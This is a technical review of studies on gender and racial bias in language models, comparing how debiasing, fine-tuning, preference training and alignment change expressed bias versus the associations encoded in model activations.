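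Debiasing generally reduced bias when the model was retrained to judge how similar two sentences are, but increased it for occupation prediction and language inference. The similarity task had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for occupation prediction and 392,700 for language inference. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that fewer training steps gave the model less opportunity to relearn the bias. The similarity data also had the smallest imbalance between masculine and feminine words, which could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

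Bias can also enter through the labels. For example, if the training data labels "A nurse is walking" as entailing "A woman is walking", the model learns that nurses are women, even though the pair of sentences is harmless without that label.

Kaneko and colleagues say their results contradict those of Jin and colleagues, and describe that earlier evidence as limited to one model and two datasets about gender. Jin and colleagues did use only one pretrained model, but they used six datasets, four of which concerned other biases. The two sets of results can both be right, because Jin and colleagues also debiased on labelled tasks, often closely related to the second task, whereas Kaneko and colleagues debiased on general news text.

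Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model for bias in the fine-tuned model. They applied Sent-debias to RoBERTa at increasing strengths and then fine-tuned it on scrubbed biographies. Even at 50 times the standard strength, the model's biases across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the model without debiasing. It was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon's occupation correctly if the surgeon was male. RoBERTa learned much the same disparities when trained on the biographies from random weights, so the biographies were enough to produce them.

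Changing the fine-tuning data did not always work either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of women and men in each occupation, the pattern of bias barely changed. Subsampling worked much better for Orgad and colleagues, who left the pronouns in the text. Balancing may help most when gender is easy to read from the text, but neither group tested this.

### Unlearning stereotypes in larger models

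More recent evidence suggests that debiasing a model before adapting it can improve its later decisions. *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (2025) reports experiments on the chat models Llama-3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with 2 to 8 billion weights. The researchers used unlearning, which trains a model to give lower probabilities to stereotyped answers, in this case about gender and money. In Phi-3, unlearning reduced the gap between the probabilities of stereotyped and opposite answers by 94.9 percent.

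They then used the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from records rewritten as text. In one version, they froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on its representations. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with small added modules. The table shows the difference in accuracy between women and men on the employment data, before and after unlearning.

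| Model | Frozen language model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.132 → 0.097 | 0.114 → 0.112 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.199 → 0.104 | 0.112 → 0.111 |
| Phi-3 | 0.127 → 0.101 | 0.093 → 0.090 |

Unlearning acted on the probabilities of answers, but in the frozen version, a new classifier that used only the model's representations became fairer. The representations must therefore have changed, although this does not show that they contain less information about gender.

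On this measure, fine-tuning removed almost all of the benefit of debiasing, partly because fine-tuning alone narrowed the gap in the original models. But on the income data, debiasing improved a measure of differences in error rates by 0.020 to 0.037 in the fine-tuned models and by only 0.003 to 0.021 in the frozen ones.

The largest improvement came from combining unlearning with counterfactual augmentation of the task data. With a frozen Llama-3.1, the difference in selection rates on the employment data was 0.080 with augmentation alone and 0.014 with both methods.

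The smallest dataset, on credit risk, gave less consistent results. Unlearning raised the fine-tuned Llama's difference in selection rates from 0.050 to 0.118. The experiments cover only yes-or-no decisions about women and men, so they do not show whether unlearning makes a chat model's longer answers fairer.

### Inference from outputs to representations and back

Fair outputs on the original task are weak evidence that debiasing changed the encoder's representations. Fair outputs after retraining are stronger evidence, provided they are fairer than those of a control model with the same training history apart from the debiasing. Researchers still have to probe the encoder to find out whether it now contains less information about gender.

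The guarantee for gender-independent representations applies only while the encoder stays frozen, because fine-tuning can reintroduce gender information. The three methods that Tokpo and colleagues tested also fell well short of independence, since stereotypes could still be detected in the representations after each one.

Changing part of a model's representations can affect its outputs. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that altering gender bias in a language model's input embeddings changed its bias on a later task. It argues that debiasing representations can help across many tasks, but only if the altered part causally affects the model's behaviour.

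Steed and colleagues removed every mention of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the training data for toxicity detection. The fine-tuned RoBERTa still had nearly the same pattern of false positives across those terms, with a correlation of 0.93. Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. The model must therefore have kept what it learned about the terms in pretraining.

The original model's bias also matters when developers adapt the model through prompts, which leave its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias in coreference resolution before and after prompting.

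The value of debiased representations therefore depends on how the encoder is used next. Someone who only writes prompts or trains a new head uses the representations as they are, but fine-tuning the whole model on a large, biased dataset may remove the benefit. Anyone who fine-tunes this way needs to measure bias in the outputs again.

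## Fine-tuning chat models against gender bias and examining their activations

Most of the models in these experiments classify text or fill in missing words. Chat models write freely, so stereotypes can appear in how they describe people. For example, a model may continue "My friend is a nurse" with "she", although nothing in the sentence indicates that the friend is a woman. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models to make fewer such assumptions, then examined the models' outputs and activations (their internal representations).

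The outputs became much less gendered, but the gender associations in the activations weakened only slightly. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly controls what the models output.

### Training and prompts

The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained them on about 12,000 examples of less biased answers. These came from *GenderAlign* (2024), a dataset made for this kind of training, and from bias benchmarks including CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ (a set of questions designed to elicit guesses based on stereotypes).

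Training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices. With the settings in this study, each adapted weight matrix W becomes

W + 2 × B × A

where B and A together can change W along at most 128 directions. LoRA may therefore leave more of the original representations in place than training every weight would. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the models did not become less biased by losing their general abilities.

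The models had already been aligned before this fine-tuning. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes Llama 3.1's post-training as several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, filtering of the model's own answers, and preference training. The experiment therefore tests what additional debiasing does to a chat model, unlike comparisons of released base models with their aligned versions.

### Scoring the outputs

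Each prompt combines a neutral person, such as "my friend" or "someone I know", with an item from one of six concepts. Professions and sports have strong gender stereotypes. The other four concepts (months, languages, diseases and colours) are controls. If the method found strong gender bias in "My friend was born in January", it would probably be measuring something other than bias.

The researchers used six neutral people and generated ten completions for each, which gave 60 completions per item. A larger Llama model labelled each completion female, male or neutral. Its instructions were to rely on explicit words such as "she" or "father" and to ignore names and stereotypes. The score for an item is

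output score = share of completions about women − share about men

It runs from −1 (every completion is about a man) to +1 (every completion is about a woman). A polarization score for each concept summarises how strongly gendered its items are, so that female and male stereotypes do not cancel out.

Before fine-tuning, Llama almost always wrote about nurses and secretaries as women and about electricians and butchers as men. Fine-tuning moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. Scores for diseases did not change meaningfully. The improvement was smaller in Mistral than in the other two models.

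A score of −0.17 can come about in very different ways, as these invented figures show:

| Completions about electricians | Men | Women | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5% | 2.5% | 5% | −0.90 |
| Suppressed expression | 17.5% | 0.5% | 82% | −0.17 |
| Weaker association | 51% | 34% | 15% | −0.17 |

In the second row, the model has learned to avoid mentioning gender, but when it does mention gender, it still chooses a man about 35 times as often as a woman. In the third row, the preference for men has nearly disappeared. Bouchouchi and colleagues report that completions became more neutral overall, which fits the suppression in the second row better, but the output score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

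### Measuring gender in the activations

To look inside the models, the researchers built a gender direction for every layer from pairs of female and male texts. They subtracted the male activations from the female ones in each pair and averaged the differences. They then adjusted the average for how much the differences vary from pair to pair:

v = Σ⁻¹ × average difference, rescaled to length 1

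Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Suppose the average difference is 2 in one coordinate and 1 in another, with uncorrelated variations whose variances are 4 and 0.25. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.5 and 4, and scaling the result to unit length gives a direction of about (0.12, 0.99). The second coordinate dominates because it separates women from men more consistently, even though the average gap there is smaller.

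The researchers then projected the activations for each prompt onto this direction. At layer 20 of Llama, "nurse" and "librarian" leaned towards the female end, and "electrician" and "programmer" towards the male end. The prompts contain no information about the person's gender, so these leanings are closer to stereotypes than the results of a biography probe, which can detect pronouns.

Any set of words will spread out somewhat along any direction, so the researchers compared each concept's spread along the gender direction with its spread along random directions. Professions and sports spread much further along the gender direction than along the random ones, but the four control concepts did not.

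After fine-tuning, the spread for professions and sports narrowed and moved closer to the random range, but stayed above it. The order of the occupations also survived. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. They made three comparisons:

- **Original activations and original outputs:** the correlation was high for professions from the earliest layers onwards, in contrast to the weak correlations in earlier studies.
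- **Fine-tuned activations and fine-tuned outputs:** the correlation was slightly lower but still high.
- **Fine-tuned activations and original outputs:** the correlation was about as high as in the original model.

The last comparison is the most informative because it shows that someone with only the fine-tuned model's activations could still work out which occupations the original model had treated as female or male.

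### Directional ablation

A correlation does not show that a model uses the gender direction when it writes. The direction might reflect another difference, such as the one between caring and manual work, that happens to line up with the outputs. Directional ablation tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the model continues with

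h′ = h − (h · v) × v

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h · v is 2. Subtracting 2 × v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. The subtraction doesn't change the part of h at right angles to v or the model's weights.

In the original Llama, ablating the direction cut the polarization of professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about the level that fine-tuning achieved. The direction therefore affects the completions, which the correlation alone could not show. An adversarial instruction brought the fine-tuned model's bias back to 0.39, and ablation then lowered it to 0.11, so the association that survived fine-tuning can still influence what the model writes.

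It is less clear how much of this effect comes from stereotypes. A model without the gender direction might stop using gendered words even where they are correct. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) found a problem of this kind when they switched off individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. They chose the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, then tested the model on stereotyped prompts, such as those about nurses, and factual ones, such as those about sisters.

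| Model's preferred answer | Stereotyped prompts, before → after | Factual prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 78.75% → 52.50% | 100% → 89.56% |
| Opposite gender | 21.25% → 17.50% | 0% → 5.49% |
| Neutral | 0% → 30.00% | 0% → 4.95% |

On the stereotyped prompts, the model improved only by giving more neutral answers; it did not choose the opposite gender more often. It also got about one in ten factual prompts wrong, having previously got all of them right. Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual knowledge of gender rely on many of the same internal mechanisms. Removing a whole direction is a different intervention, but it could also cause factual errors. If so, the drop from 0.44 to 0.08 overstates how much of the direction is stereotype. Testing prompts such as "My sister is a nurse", where "she" is correct, would help to show whether this happens.

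In question answering, removing a bias direction may also change how readily a model answers "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) addresses this problem by building a direction that leaves out the part linked to that answer.

Another useful control is a disturbance of the same size in a random direction. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses this control on a model that answers questions about images. Removing a gender direction at one layer reduced "female" answers for nurses to 30 percent, whereas the random disturbance had no such effect. Bouchouchi and colleagues compare ablation only with unmodified activations. The size and direction of their effect make general damage an unlikely explanation, but a random control would rule it out more firmly.

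The effect may also depend on the model. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) switched off the neurons that contributed most to several kinds of bias. Bias on BBQ fell by 85 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 22 percent in Gemma 3 and 26 percent in OLMo 3. The figures of 0.44 and 0.08 come from the same Llama model, which may be unusually easy to change in this way.

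### Language exercises and bedtime stories

Sentence completion is convenient to measure, but few people use a chat model for it. So Bouchouchi and colleagues also asked the models to write bedtime stories and short reading texts for English learners, using the same professions. They allowed up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, twice as many as before.

In the language exercises, fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarization from 0.28 to 0.08. The activations still showed clear gender associations, but their order matched the model's outputs much less closely than before. This would be expected if fine-tuning suppressed the associations in the outputs without removing them from the model.

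Fine-tuning did not reduce bias in the bedtime stories. The associations in the activations remained strong, and the stories still reflected them. Ablating the gender direction in the original model did reduce bias in its stories, so the direction contributes to bias in this task too.

The paper's sample texts suggest why the two tasks differ. Before fine-tuning, the model's exercise about a librarian introduced a woman called Emily. After fine-tuning, its exercise explained what librarians do and referred to them as "they". The fine-tuned model's bedtime story about a nurse had a woman called Emma as its main character. A model that has learned to leave gender out can easily do so in an explanation, but not in a story about one person. When the character needs a gender, the earlier bias can reappear. The study did not test this, and the difference may also arise because stories are unlike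 the training examples in length and style.

Half of the story prompts are about a child who wants to be, or grows up to be, a nurse or an electrician. The score for these stories may therefore reflect the model's biases about children's ambitions as well as about adult workers.

### How much encoded bias remained

In the paper's data, alignment reduced both expressed and encoded bias, but it reduced encoded bias much less. The score for electricians moved about four-fifths of the way to zero, whereas the spread in the activations narrowed only slightly. The paper's title, which says that alignment reduces expressed "but not encoded" bias, would be more accurate if it described this as a difference in degree.

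Comparing expressed bias with encoded bias requires care because the two scores have different units. The output score depends on which word the model chooses, and if "he" is only slightly more likely than "they", a small internal change can make "they" the usual answer. A large fall in expressed bias and a small fall in encoded bias could therefore both come from one modest change to the model's associations, without a separate mechanism that suppresses them.

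The rank correlations can't show whether the associations shrank, because they depend only on order. If fine-tuning reduced every profession's projection to a tenth of its original value, the order and the correlation would stay the same. The comparison with random directions and the ablation results provide the evidence that the associations remained substantial. With only 14 professions, a rank correlation must also exceed about 0.54 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and small differences between two correlations mean little.

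Projecting activations onto a single straight direction may also well understate the strength of a stereotype. *MANCE* (2026) compared an overall gender direction with directions estimated around individual texts and found an average angle of 52 to 56 degrees between them, depending on the layer. At those angles, the overall direction captures only about 56 to 62 percent of the size of a change along the local one, though some of the gap may be noise in the local estimates.

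*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a more direct demonstration in Llama-2-7B using activation addition, a standard method that shifts activations along a gender direction. The shift made the model prefer words for the other gender in 92.6 percent of cases, but a new probe could still identify the original gender with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent before the shift. Shifting activations along one direction can therefore reverse the outputs while leaving the original gender easy to detect. The same may be true of ablation, so its success does not show that all of the encoded bias lies along the deleted direction.

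A probe's result can also look like chance when there are few texts and few of them contain a clue about gender. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) calculate how well a probe can do when only some texts contain a clue. Suppose 30 percent do, and the probe detects every clue. If it compares a random text about a woman with a random text about a man, at least one of them contains a clue 51 percent of the time. The probe gets these pairs right, and half of the rest by guessing, so it succeeds in 75.5 percent of comparisons even though the model encodes every clue perfectly. Hai and Li argue that when a small test gives a result close to chance, an auditor should call the test too weak rather than call the model unbiased.

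These problems mostly affect claims that bias is gone. Bouchouchi and colleagues still found associations above the random range, so the problems are unlikely to undermine their main finding.

Measuring with one direction can also overstate a stereotype. The direction comes from texts about actual women and men, so it captures factual gender along with anything else that differs between those texts. An occupation may lean towards the female end because the model is about to write "she", because its name often appears near women's names, or because of some other shared property. The random baseline shows that the lean is unusually large, but not what caused it.

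### Training on bias benchmarks

The models were fine-tuned on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ, which consist of short, structured items meant to expose stereotypes. A sentence like "My friend is a nurse" resembles these items more than a bedtime story does. The models may have learned how to respond to this kind of test, which would explain why their outputs improved in short completions and language exercises but not in stories.

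*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in safety-trained commercial models. The models suppressed stereotypes when a task looked like a bias test and expressed them when it did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.156 on question answering but 0.815 on sentence completion, where safety training led to few refusals. These results show that a good result on one task may not carry over to another, but the study measures only outputs, so it does not show what the models encode.

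Bouchouchi and colleagues also had no control model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary text, so their results can't show how much of the large fall in expressed bias, or the small fall in encoded bias, came from the debiasing examples. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments on RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning alone made gender much harder to extract. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) included such a control in experiments with chat models, among them Llama 3.1 8B, and found that much of the apparent reduction in bias may come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the training data.

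### Preference training

Bouchouchi and colleagues trained their models to imitate good answers. Developers also use preference training, most often direct preference optimization (DPO). No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the full experiment with DPO, although several cover parts of it.

The closest evidence about a model's internals concerns toxic language. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2, a small early language model, less toxic. The weights that promote toxic words hardly changed, and deliberately activating them could still produce toxic text. Every group of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. These results are good evidence that the capacity for toxic text remained, but many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the activations. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024)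 examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the leading explanation, in which DPO suppresses a few toxic neurons, was incomplete.

The new evidence on gender comes from models' outputs. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 2.77 times as high after DPO. Training shifted the whole range of occupations towards women but kept their stereotyped order. Fine-tuning similarly preserved the order of occupations in Bouchouchi and colleagues' models.

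DPO can make a model's outputs more one-sided. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models predicted a software developer was a woman 8 percent of the time before training, 2 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 0 percent after DPO. In the United States, 21 percent of software developers are women. The paper attributes the result to DPO driving a model towards a single best reply, whereas a balanced set of replies requires variety. Whether preference training suppresses a stereotype may therefore depend on whether it rewards neutral replies.

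Explicit and indirect tests can also give different results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which additional preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. This again fits a change in expression, but confirming it would require measuring the activations before and after DPO.

### Larger models and racial bias

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied somewhat larger chat models, mainly Gemma-3-12B, with a further test on Qwen2.5-14B. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched in income, credit score and other financial details. In each pair, one applicant had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The models approved both groups at similar rates and with similar confidence.

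Inside Gemma, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. This difference alone is weak evidence of bias, because the model has to represent the groups' different names. The researchers therefore tested whether it could affect decisions by adding it to an applicant's activations, a technique known as steering. Some interventions reversed nearly all of the decisions. Differences taken from late layers, where steering had little effect, also changed decisions when the researchers inserted them into a middle layer.

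Steering worked much better in one direction than in the other. In Gemma, pushing the activations of applicants with white-associated names towards those of Black applicants had a far larger effect than the reverse. The pattern was the opposite in Qwen. A test of outputs would not reveal this imbalance, since both models treated the groups alike in ordinary use.

Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40 before adding it, which pushed the activations much further than a change of name does. Their result therefore shows only that the models contain a racial signal that can affect decisions when strongly amplified. Directional ablation instead tests whether the models' ordinary outputs depend on the signal, and here those outputs were already fair.

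The study also has no measurements from before alignment, so it cannot show how training affected the signal, if at all. It extends to larger models and to race the finding that a model with fair outputs can still contain usable group information, but it does not replicate Bouchouchi and colleagues' finding about what debiasing changes.

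## Comparisons of base models with their aligned versions

Fine-tuning aimed only at gender bias can leave most of a chat model's gender associations in place. Developers' own alignment training is much broader. Researchers can study its effects without training anything, because companies such as Meta release many models as both a base model and an aligned model built from it.

These comparisons give conflicting results. In Llama-2's last layer, gender associations are mostly more balanced in the aligned version than in the base model. In Llama 3, alignment seems to have weakened an internal signal for race, while some of the model's outputs became more biased. In a model that takes images as input, the base and aligned versions show much the same pattern.

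### What alignment changes besides bias

A base model and its aligned version share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the later training. The comparison doesn't show which part of that training caused it. Alignment teaches a model to follow instructions, hold conversations, decline some requests and write in a certain style, and any of these changes could affect a bias score.

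OLMo 3 illustrates the problem because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of the model after each training stage. The last stage uses tasks whose answers a program can check, which have no obvious connection with gender. Yet Gadhia and colleagues found that the model wrote about women even more often after this stage, with the odds rising from 2.77 to 3.14 times those of the base model. They also found that the data from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones and linked most of the occupations they studied with men. The gender balance of that data therefore can't explain why the model shifted towards women.

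Prompts are another confound. A base model continues text, so researchers usually give it the start of a passage, whereas an aligned model gets an instruction in a chat format. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions in the role of people with different demographic traits, under three conditions:

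- the base model with a plain-text prompt
- the aligned model with the same plain-text prompt
- the aligned model with its chat format.

Comparing the two models on the plain prompt isolates the effect of the changed weights, and comparing the aligned model's answers in the two formats isolates that of the format. On the plain prompt, the two models' biases were about the same size, with an average total variation of 0.24 to 0.27 in both. The design doesn't suit every model, since an aligned version of Mistral-7B gave usable answers to the plain prompt only 78.3 percent of the time.

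### Models that decline to answer

Alignment can also lower a bias score by teaching a model to abstain. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, tested 12 pairs of base and aligned models on BBQ. Some BBQ questions give too little information to choose between two groups, so the correct answer is "unknown". For these questions, the score is

score = 100 × share of questions not answered "unknown" × lean

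The lean is +1 if every answer that names a group fits the stereotype, −1 if every such answer goes against it, and 0 if the two kinds of answer are equally common. Suppose a base model has a lean of 0.30 and answers "unknown" 40 percent of the time. Its score is 100 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 18. If alignment raises the share of "unknown" answers to 95 percent and leaves the lean unchanged, the score drops to 100 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5.

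The bias score moved closer to zero in 8 of the 12 pairs of real models. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the largest improvements, from 18.59 to 1.38. Abstention was probably not the only reason, because its bias also fell from 31.37 to 4.78 on questions where the text does give the answer, and that score leaves out "unknown" answers. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the first score rose from 11.95 to 15.71 and the second from 17.67 to 30.97.

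Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a set of questions with no "unknown" option. Aligned models that had mostly abstained on BBQ gave answers that leaned towards gender stereotypes. Jeong and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches models to abstain and changes their representations little. To compare representations, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts that are represented similarly in one model are also represented similarly in the other. CKA compares the representations as a whole, so gender associations could change considerably with little effect on the score.

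A probe can test more directly for associations that a model declines to express. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained probes on harmless comparisons, such as whether "happy" or "sad" is more positive. They then applied the probes to pairs of countries, religions and political views. The aligned Mistral-7B declined to make such comparisons, but a probe on its representations ranked European countries above African ones. The study covers mostly aligned models, so it shows that they contain these associations but not whether alignment weakened them.

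### Gender and occupations in Llama-2

*A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models* (Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with its aligned version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for gender bias. The alignment included training on human feedback for safety.

Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so a word's representation can depend only on the words before it. In "The man is a firefighter", the representation of "firefighter" can reflect "man", but not the other way round. The researchers therefore built a dataset, WinoDec, in which each text links an occupation and a gendered word in both orders, such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." It combines 100 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, with 20 male and 20 female words.

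For each text, they computed the cosine between the last-layer representations of the gender word and the occupation. They then compared the cosines for male and female words using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60 percent of the cosines for female words and 35 percent of those for male words are below 0.4, the gap at 0.4 is 0.25. The KS distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

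| Position of the two words | Occupations | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the second sentence | Stereotypically female | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Both in the second sentence | Stereotypically male | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| Gender word in the first sentence, occupation in the second | Stereotypically female | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Gender word in the first sentence, occupation in the second | Stereotypically male | 0.092 | 0.078 |

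The difference between male and female words shrank in three of the four comparisons. In the other, it grew from a statistically insignificant 0.049 to a significant 0.084. This increase is an exception to the paper's conclusion that disparities fell consistently.

The KS distance has no sign, so it cannot show whether a difference fits a stereotype. When both words were in the second sentence, the base model placed female words closer than male words to stereotypically female occupations, as expected, but also to stereotypically male ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from a general tendency for female words to lie closer to occupation words, rather than from stereotypes about occupations such as nurse or firefighter. Alignment could shrink the difference by reducing this tendency.

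Alignment also changed the cosines much more than it changed the gap between genders. For stereotypically female occupations, with both words in the second sentence, the distance between the base and aligned models was 0.334 for female words and 0.431 for male words. A broad change to the last layer, unrelated to bias, could have narrowed the gap. A control model trained to follow instructions without any safety training would help rule this out.

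The sentences also state each person's gender, so the cosine between "man" and "firefighter" doesn't directly measure what the model assumes about a firefighter's gender when the text doesn't state it.

### A debiased BERT

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues made a similar comparison between BERT-large and a version that other researchers had debiased with counterfactual augmentation. They fine-tuned both versions on 60,000 job applications to predict which candidates a recruitment system would shortlist, then compared the words "male" and "female" with the name of the job. Because counterfactual augmentation changes the text a model learns from, the result does not show what happens when training targets a model's outputs on a task.

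| Texts | Original BERT | Debiased BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for human resources jobs | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| Applications for plumbing jobs | 0.520 | 0.160 (not significant) |
| Invented sentences about various jobs | 0.250 (not significant) | 0.150 (not significant) |

The distance fell by at least half for both real jobs. However, the original model had placed "female" closer than "male" to "plumber", so for that job debiasing reduced a difference opposite to the stereotype. The invented sentences showed no significant difference before or after debiasing, so their apparent improvement is weak evidence.

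The remaining distance of 0.160 for plumbing does not show that the debiased model is balanced either. Judging by the reported p-values, that test used only about 50 cosines for each gender, while each Llama-2 test used about 1,000. In Llama-2, a slightly smaller distance of 0.151 was highly significant.

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues describe the debiasing as successful, but they did not measure whether the BERT models shortlisted women and men more equally or whether Llama-2-Chat's answers were less biased. They leave the connection between representations and outputs to future work. Their results therefore show that representations differ between the versions, but they do not show that fairer outputs came with fairer representations.

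### Associations and outputs in Llama-2

In *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) did measure both internal associations and outputs in the same pair of Llama-2 models. They tested seven categories of stereotypes about women, using embeddings for the associations and short narratives for the outputs. The two measures had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.0008) in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the base model's results were inconsistent. In BERT, where they used predictions of hidden words instead of narratives, the correlation was 0.39 and fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

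This finding is compatible with more balanced associations in Llama-2-Chat, because a correlation does not show how strong the associations are.

The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment hides associations from the outputs, because hiding them should weaken the correlation. One possible explanation is that the aligned model followed the narrative prompts more reliably. A base model may drift from the requested story, which adds noise to the output measure and lowers the correlation even if its associations influence its writing just as much. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem stress that prompt design strongly affects whether a bias appears.

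### Race and word associations in Llama 3

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment had opposite effects on two kinds of output bias. They tested the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on prompts drawn from a set of 9,232. Each prompt pairs the words "black" and "white" with words from one of three groups: weapons and harmless objects, guilt and innocence, or unpleasant and pleasant adjectives.

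An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that, for example, "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". An implicit prompt asks the model to assign "black" and "white" to the two words, without mentioning any belief about them. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit statements and, on the implicit task, pair "black" with the negative word (here, "grenade") half the time.

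| Prompt | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |
| Implicit, with an instruction to treat the words as colours | – | 93.6% |

Alignment greatly reduced explicit bias but raised implicit bias. The aligned model gave nearly the same results whether or not the prompt described "black" and "white" as colours, but very different results when names made race clear. Sun and colleagues therefore suspected that the aligned model treats the ambiguous words as colours. They suggest that its safety training has no effect without a signal that race is involved.

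The base model may also have been worse at the task. A model whose answers don't depend on the words' meanings, for example because it always copies their order, would score about 50 percent because the prompts vary the order. If two-thirds of the base model's answers were like this and the rest were as biased as the aligned model's, its implicit score would be about 64 percent, as observed. Its explicit score of 49.6 percent is also close to what arbitrary answers would produce. Some of the rise in implicit bias could therefore come from better instruction following, which makes an existing association easier to see.

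### Testing the meaning of a representation by activation patching

To find out how the models represented the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching. This technique copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They applied it to the smaller Llama 3 8B in four steps:

1. They asked the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. The placeholder was "something", because the two answers then had similar probabilities.
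2. They ran an association prompt and stored the activations for "black" and "white" at one layer.
3. They asked the first question again, but replaced the activations of the placeholder with the stored ones.
4. They measured how the two probabilities changed, then repeated the process for every layer and averaged the results.

The resulting score is

race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

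For example, if the probability of "color" rises by 0.10 and that of "race" falls by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that the activations carry the meaning of a color more than that of a race.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with Black or white people | −0.038 | −0.345 |

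In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as words that the prompt described as colours, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94 across layers. The names produced a strong shift towards race, so the aligned model does represent race when the text makes it clear.

The comparison with the base model is less convincing. Sun and colleagues interpret scores near zero as a sign that the base model represents both meanings. But its score was also near zero for names like DeShawn, which are not colours. The base model may be bad at answering the question about the placeholder, which would make its scores weak evidence of what its activations contain. Alignment changes both the representation and the model's ability to report on it, and this test cannot separate the two effects.

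A second method has a similar problem. Using the 70B models, the researchers inserted activations into a prompt that asks the model to describe them in its own words. On implicit prompts, the base model produced an average of 96 descriptions related to race and the aligned model 25. But the number also fell on explicit prompts, from 130 to 52, even though the aligned model readily rejects racist statements there. Aligned models may avoid writing about race even when they represent it, so counting descriptions could exaggerate the loss.

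### Restoring information about race

Interventions in the aligned model provide stronger evidence because they do not depend on a comparison with the base model. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The model linked "black" with weapons on 57.5 percent of prompts, down from 90 percent, and with guilt on 82.5 percent, down from 100 percent.

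Inserting the activations in early layers reduced the bias most, and inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have reduced the bias, although inserting activations from an unrelated text would have been a better control.

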